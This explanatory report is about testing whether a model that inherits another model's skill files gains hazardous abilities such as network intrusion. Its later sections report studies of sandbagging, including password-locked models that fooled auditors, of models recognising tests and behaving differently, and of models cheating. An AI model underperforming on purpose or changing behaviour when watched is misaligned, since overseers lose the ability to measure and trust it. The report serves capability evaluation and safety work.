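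The rule applies to an effect of −11 points only once the standard error falls below 5.5 points. If each comparison used four runs with the skill and four without, and about half of all runs succeeded, that would take roughly 40 comparisons, or more than 300 runs. An organisation that does each job only once would collect no such comparisons. A skill for a rare task might never reach the minimum of ten, in which case it would stay protected for as long as the library existed.

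"Harmful" in these records also means only that a skill lowers success on tasks, so the rule would keep an effective break-in procedure. Unlearning could make such a skill look even more valuable, because the system retires some skills when the model succeeds without them, and B would now fail without A's procedure. Zhu and colleagues add that if a model forgets an ability, its failures may lead the system to write a retired skill again. If B kept training in such a system after unlearning, the system might recreate the procedure that the developer wanted to remove.

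Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence requirement keeps harmful skills in place, and they call for additional checks in real deployments that do not require waiting for statistics. Their system already keeps a list of removed skills and rejects new skills that closely resemble those on the list. A developer could add a dangerous skill to such a list as soon as a reviewer or a joint test identified it.

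## Why a model may not show what its library allows

Suppose B scores 18 on a joint test with A's library, well below the hypothetical threshold of 30. A user might still get better results from the same model and files. B may have overlooked A's procedures, followed them badly, refused to use them, or recognised the test and held back. The library may also improve after the test ends.

### Finding the right skill

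As a library grows, agents become less likely to open the skill they need. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured this on SkillsBench. They first gave agents only the skills that helped with a task, then mixed them into libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. They used a task only if each of its skills, on its own, had raised the model's pass rate by at least four percentage points. This left 38 task-model pairs (21 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 2,545 runs.

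The average pass rate fell by 8 points with 52 skills, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202. With 202 skills, the rate across all runs fell from about 47% to 27%. The table shows which skills the agents opened.

| Library | Only helpful skills | At least one unhelpful skill | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | 88.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 52 skills | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% |
| 102 skills | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% |
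| 202 skills | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% |

To find the cause, Song and Wei wrote the pass rate as

pass rate = π₁ρ₁ + π₂ρ₂ + π₃ρ₃.

Each π is the share of runs in one of the table's last three columns, and each ρ is the pass rate within that group. A larger library can shift runs into groups that succeed less often, which Song and Wei call skill shadowing. It can also lower the pass rate within a group by giving the agent more text to read, which they call context overhead. They attribute 14 points of the drop with 202 skills to shadowing and 7 to overhead. The interval for overhead runs from −13 to +25 points, so overhead may have no effect or a larger one than shadowing.

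Similar descriptions caused some of the failures. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, the description of a skill for extracting video frames matched the request better than the descriptions of the helpful skills did, and agents opened the wrong skill in all 26 runs. More often, agents opened no skill at all. Haiku did this in 65.9% of runs with the largest library, up from 19.1% with only the helpful skills. Sonnet rarely did, but it opened at least one unhelpful skill in 14.0% of runs. Sonnet's overall loss is also less certain, with an estimated drop of 15 points and an interval from −11 to +41 when the calculation accounts for the choice of tasks.

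*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found a steeper decline in two models, which chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills but only about 20% of the time from 200. The decline also depends on the search software. *SkillZip* (2026) kept the tasks fixed while expanding a library from 200 to 100,000 skills. One search method's rate of confusing similar skills rose from 8.5% to 48.2%, while a method that searches sections within each skill lost accuracy much more slowly.

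A crowded library therefore offers little protection against misuse, because someone who wants B to use a particular procedure can name the file or delete the others. An evaluator can imitate this by repeating the hazardous tasks with the relevant skills already in B's prompt.

### Following the skill

An agent that opens the right skill may still not follow it. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored opening and following separately, using 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. They scored only requirements that a strong model would not have met without reading the skill. Eight models attempted the tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how often five of them opened the skill and, when they did, the weighted share of its required steps they followed.

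| Model | Opened skill, Claude Code | Opened skill, Codex | Steps followed, Claude Code | Steps followed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% | 59.0% | 30.4% |

In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the skill on only a third of tasks, but then followed it as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did. An evaluator who looked only at final scores in that harness would have concluded that the model failed to carry out procedures, when it had failed to open the files. In Codex, by contrast, Qwen3.6-Max opened more skills but followed only about half as many of their steps.

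Han and colleagues also repeated the Codex runs with the whole skill in the prompt. This helped most where a model had rarely opened skills on its own. When a model used the skill both with and without preloading, it followed the instructions about equally well each time. Preloading A's skills would therefore correct for a poor search but probably not for careless execution.

Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which a model opened the skill with runs on the same tasks without a library. When the model followed the skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did without the skill. It would commit to the skill's tools or format and then not finish the procedure. B's joint score could therefore be lower than its isolated score even if A's procedure works.

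Lan and colleagues traced such failures to steps that a skill's author had left implicit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, found that weak models often failed even when the instructions were explicit. In 86% of these models' failed runs, the agent broke a requirement that the skill stated. This figure comes from 103 task-skill pairs, chosen from 607 because the skills had helped stronger models much more than weak ones, so it describes difficult cases.

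The most common failures in those runs involved tools. Agents stopped after one or two tool calls, tried to use a file format as if it were a tool, or gave up after an error. Others mistook an example in the skill for the task itself, met only some of the requirements, or did not check a wrong answer. Unlearning may make such problems more likely, since one unlearned model in AUBench hardly ever used its search tool on forget-set questions.

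### How much rewriting still tests the inherited library

Evaluators can recover some of the lost performance by rewriting skills for the new model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the strong model Kimi-K3 rewrote skills for three weak models, and their average score rose from 29.4% to 38.7%. The weakest, Gemma-4-E4B, went from 2.9% to 17.0%. Kimi-K3 used a guide to common failures, which raised scores by 5.1 to 6.0 points more than a one-sentence request to make the skill work for all models. But when the weak models used the guide to rewrite their own skills without feedback, their average fell from 29.4% to 27.1%, so asking the new model to rewrite its inherited skills before the test is not enough.

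A more thorough approach is to turn the instructions into a program. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira et al., 2026) describes software that carries out a skill's steps in the prescribed order and leaves the model only the decisions that need judgement. On 11 skills where following the procedure was part of the task, four models followed the plain text 26.2% to 54.0% of the time on average. With the programs, the figure was as high as 100%. The method also raised scores on SkillsBench by 3.5 to 35.7 points.

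*SkVM* (2026) explains that a skill may not suit the model, the harness or the working environment, and that a fix for one combination may not work for another. No fixed set of rewriting rules covers every case. An evaluator would therefore need to adapt A's skills to B in the harness B's users will have.

However, the more an evaluator changes the skills, the less the test measures what B inherited. Lan and colleagues require an adapted skill to keep its original purpose. Yang and colleagues discard any rewrite that gives away the answer and use the original skill instead. Both rules are useful, but a strong rewriter can follow them and still add dangerous knowledge that A never wrote down.

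In the earlier example, A's skill includes an instruction to adjust the settings if the first attempt fails. Moving that instruction to the top, or adding a reminder to check the result, makes it easier to follow, but listing the settings to try adds information. That information is still inherited if it comes from logs of A's work. If the rewriter supplies it, B is using a library that the evaluator partly wrote.

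The evaluator can measure how much A's file helps by asking the same rewriter to write a skill for the task without seeing the file. If B scores 35 with the rewritten file and 33 with the new one, A's file contributed little. The score of 35 could still count in the release decision if B's users have access to an equally good rewriter.

### Refusals and hidden ability

An open refusal is easy to find in a log, and evaluators can then test a helpful-only version of the model. A poor attempt at a task is harder to interpret. *Sandbagging* means that a model conceals its true capabilities during an evaluation. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that developers might cause sandbagging by accident. Training that removes only explicit refusals could teach a model to underperform without saying so. Shallow unlearning could also hide a dangerous ability without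 removing it, and B might be such a case.

Taylor and colleagues set two teams against each other to see whether testers could recognise sandbagging. One team trained five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the underperforming models.

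After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbaggers and mistaken all three normal models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

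Training on one correct demonstration of a task from the same test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on demonstrations from other tests did not, and neither did training against refusals. But training on the single demonstration sometimes improved normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being made to.

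This ambiguity matters less for a release decision. If one demonstration restores B's ability to break into networks, anyone who can fine-tune B could probably restore it too, whether the training uncovered an old skill or taught it again. The demonstration could come from records of A's successful runs. The evaluator should train B in the same way before both the isolated and the joint test, so that any difference between the scores comes from the library.

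Researchers have tried to detect underperformance without training the model:

- A multiple-choice score below chance can reveal hidden knowledge. With four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25%, and a much lower score suggests that it recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed this idea from clinical tests for people who may be feigning impairment. But small models that had been told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The method also cannot help with a break-in task, where a model without the ability scores zero.
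- Probes are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. One correctly flagged a sandbagging model in Taylor and colleagues' study, but the normal models' odd habits also set probes off. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that probes work unevenly across models and types of deception.
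- *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses only a series of scores, so an outside evaluator would not need the model's weights. It rests on a simplified mathematical model of an agent under test.

Comparing related runs can narrow down the cause without settling it. An evaluator could give B a harmless task that needs the same steps as the hazardous one. If B has A's skill open in both runs and completes the harmless task but stops early on the hazardous one, it may be unwilling. If it fails both at the same step, it probably lacks the ability or cannot follow that part of the skill.

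### Recognising a test

Frontier models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a set of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked whether each was a test. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

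These models answered a direct question about a transcript. During an actual test, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or it may notice without changing its behavior. Its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it notices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts.

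Evidence that this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that it was less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another in which noticing a test and acting on that knowledge were separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

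The Sonnet experiment and the declined assessment concern how a model behaves, not how much it can do. In a capability test, a model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the score in either direction. Li and colleagues note that the model might underperform on purpose or exploit that awareness to cheat.

The contents of the skill folder may make a test more or less obvious to B. A folder full of A's old work, with real project names and outdated notes, would resemble ordinary use, while one with a single polished attack skill might look staged. This is a reason to test B both with the full library, which is more realistic, and with the relevant skills preloaded, so that B doesn't have to find them.

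### Safety margins

In 2024, METR's example protocol added a safety margin to a model's measured abilities, in case post-training enhancements made the model more dangerous after the test. The developer might make these enhancements before the next evaluation, or malicious or reckless outsiders might make them, particularly if they had stolen the model's weights.

To estimate how large the margin should be, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. OpenAI's post-training had raised a basic agent's success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% for the raw model to about 30% for the June 2023 release. METR then gave the agent better prompts and more tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The modified agent succeeded on about 38% of tasks, but the difference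 could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model well for agent work, though it still expected some room for improvement.

Newer results suggest that skill files alone can produce large gains. In *SkillRevise*, GPT-5.5 wrote a skill for each task and revised it up to three times, using evidence from the runs and test results. Researchers then kept the best version. The models that used the skills kept the same weights. The table compares success rates with no skill and with the best version. SWE-Skills-Bench-Hard has 70 software-engineering tasks.

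| Model | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0% → 61.6% | 40.0% → 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6% → 51.2% | 45.7% → 44.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.6% → 43.0% | 35.7% → 38.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7.0% → 31.4% | 31.4% → 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.3% → 47.7% | 32.9% → 42.9% |

GPT-5.5's gain of 25.6 points on SkillsBench is about as large as the gain METR attributed to OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and because the revision process had several attempts at each task used for scoring. But the extra attempts do not explain the whole gain. When GPT-5.5 rewrote its skills freely, with the same number of rounds and feedback from the tests, it solved 33 of the 86 tasks, compared with 53 for the full method.

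These results are most relevant to an attacker who can practise on a target and see what works, such as someone with a copy of the software they want to break into. They are less relevant to an attacker who gets only one attempt at an unfamiliar network.

The right margin is hard to choose for B, which scored 18 against a threshold of 30. A further gain of 7 points, like GPT-5.5's on the software tasks, would leave B below the threshold at 25, but a gain like the one on SkillsBench would take it to about 44. A developer could get a more relevant figure by letting the library grow through as much practice as they expect before the next test, then measuring B again on hazardous tasks.

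The improvement may also come quickly. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% with its initial skills and 54.7% after one round of revising them, while two more rounds added only 7 points. If libraries in use improve at a similar pace, B could reach the threshold well before a scheduled retest.

### Realistic and maximal elicitation

A realistic test measures B with the library, search function and instructions that its users have. A maximal test gives B the best skills and support the evaluator can provide. The two scores can differ greatly, so treating one as the other would mislead a developer.

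As *SkillCoach* (2026) observes, many skill tests give an agent only the right skills. Their results may therefore overstate what an ordinary employee would get from B. But someone who intends harm could fix an untidy library, a poor search function or a badly written skill.

The evaluator should remove every obstacle that a likely attacker could remove, which is also the standard for a credible library. Deleting irrelevant skills takes minutes, and switching to another harness may take an afternoon. Many people could also pay for a strong model to rewrite a few files, but not for weeks of work by specialists in network intrusion, which a government could afford. The EU Code of Practice also ties elicitation to what the relevant attackers could do.

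Maximal elicitation can overstate the risk. If a specialist spends a month improving A's skills, B's high score may reflect the specialist's knowledge more than the library's. Safeguards based on that score could block legitimate security work to prevent an attack that few people could carry out. Evaluators can report B's score at each stage: with the library as they found it, with the relevant skills preloaded, after rewriting, and after any fine-tuning. They should also record the hours and models that each stage required, because a score that crosses the threshold after an afternoon's work warrants a different response from one that takes a month to reach it.

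### Securing the improved skills

Strong elicitation can leave the evaluator with better attack instructions than anyone had before the test. Improved skills also help models other than the one they were written for. *SkillRevise* tested four other models on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, giving them GPT-5.5's skills for those tasks. All four did better than they had with no skill, though each did better still with skills revised for it. If an evaluator's skill files leaked, attackers could therefore try them with other models, including ones they run on their own computers without a developer's safeguards. Skill files are also far smaller than a model's weights, so they are easier to copy unnoticed.

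An evaluator can reduce the danger by creating less of this material. The evaluator could first use harmless tasks with similar steps to estimate how much rewriting the skills would raise B's score. If B's current score plus that gain would still be far below the threshold, the evaluator may not need to improve the hazardous skills. If B crosses the threshold early, the developer already has enough evidence to require stronger safeguards, and further work on the skills would mainly make them more dangerous.

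Any files the evaluator does create need protection similar to that given to a dangerous model's weights. The evaluator should keep them in an isolated environment with few authorised users, and give outside reviewers scores and hashes instead of copies. Logs need the same protection because they can contain the full text of every skill B opened.

The test must also stay separate from everyday work. If B saves what it learned to the company's shared folder, or if persistent memory stays on, the evaluators' best attack procedures could enter the library that the next model inherits.
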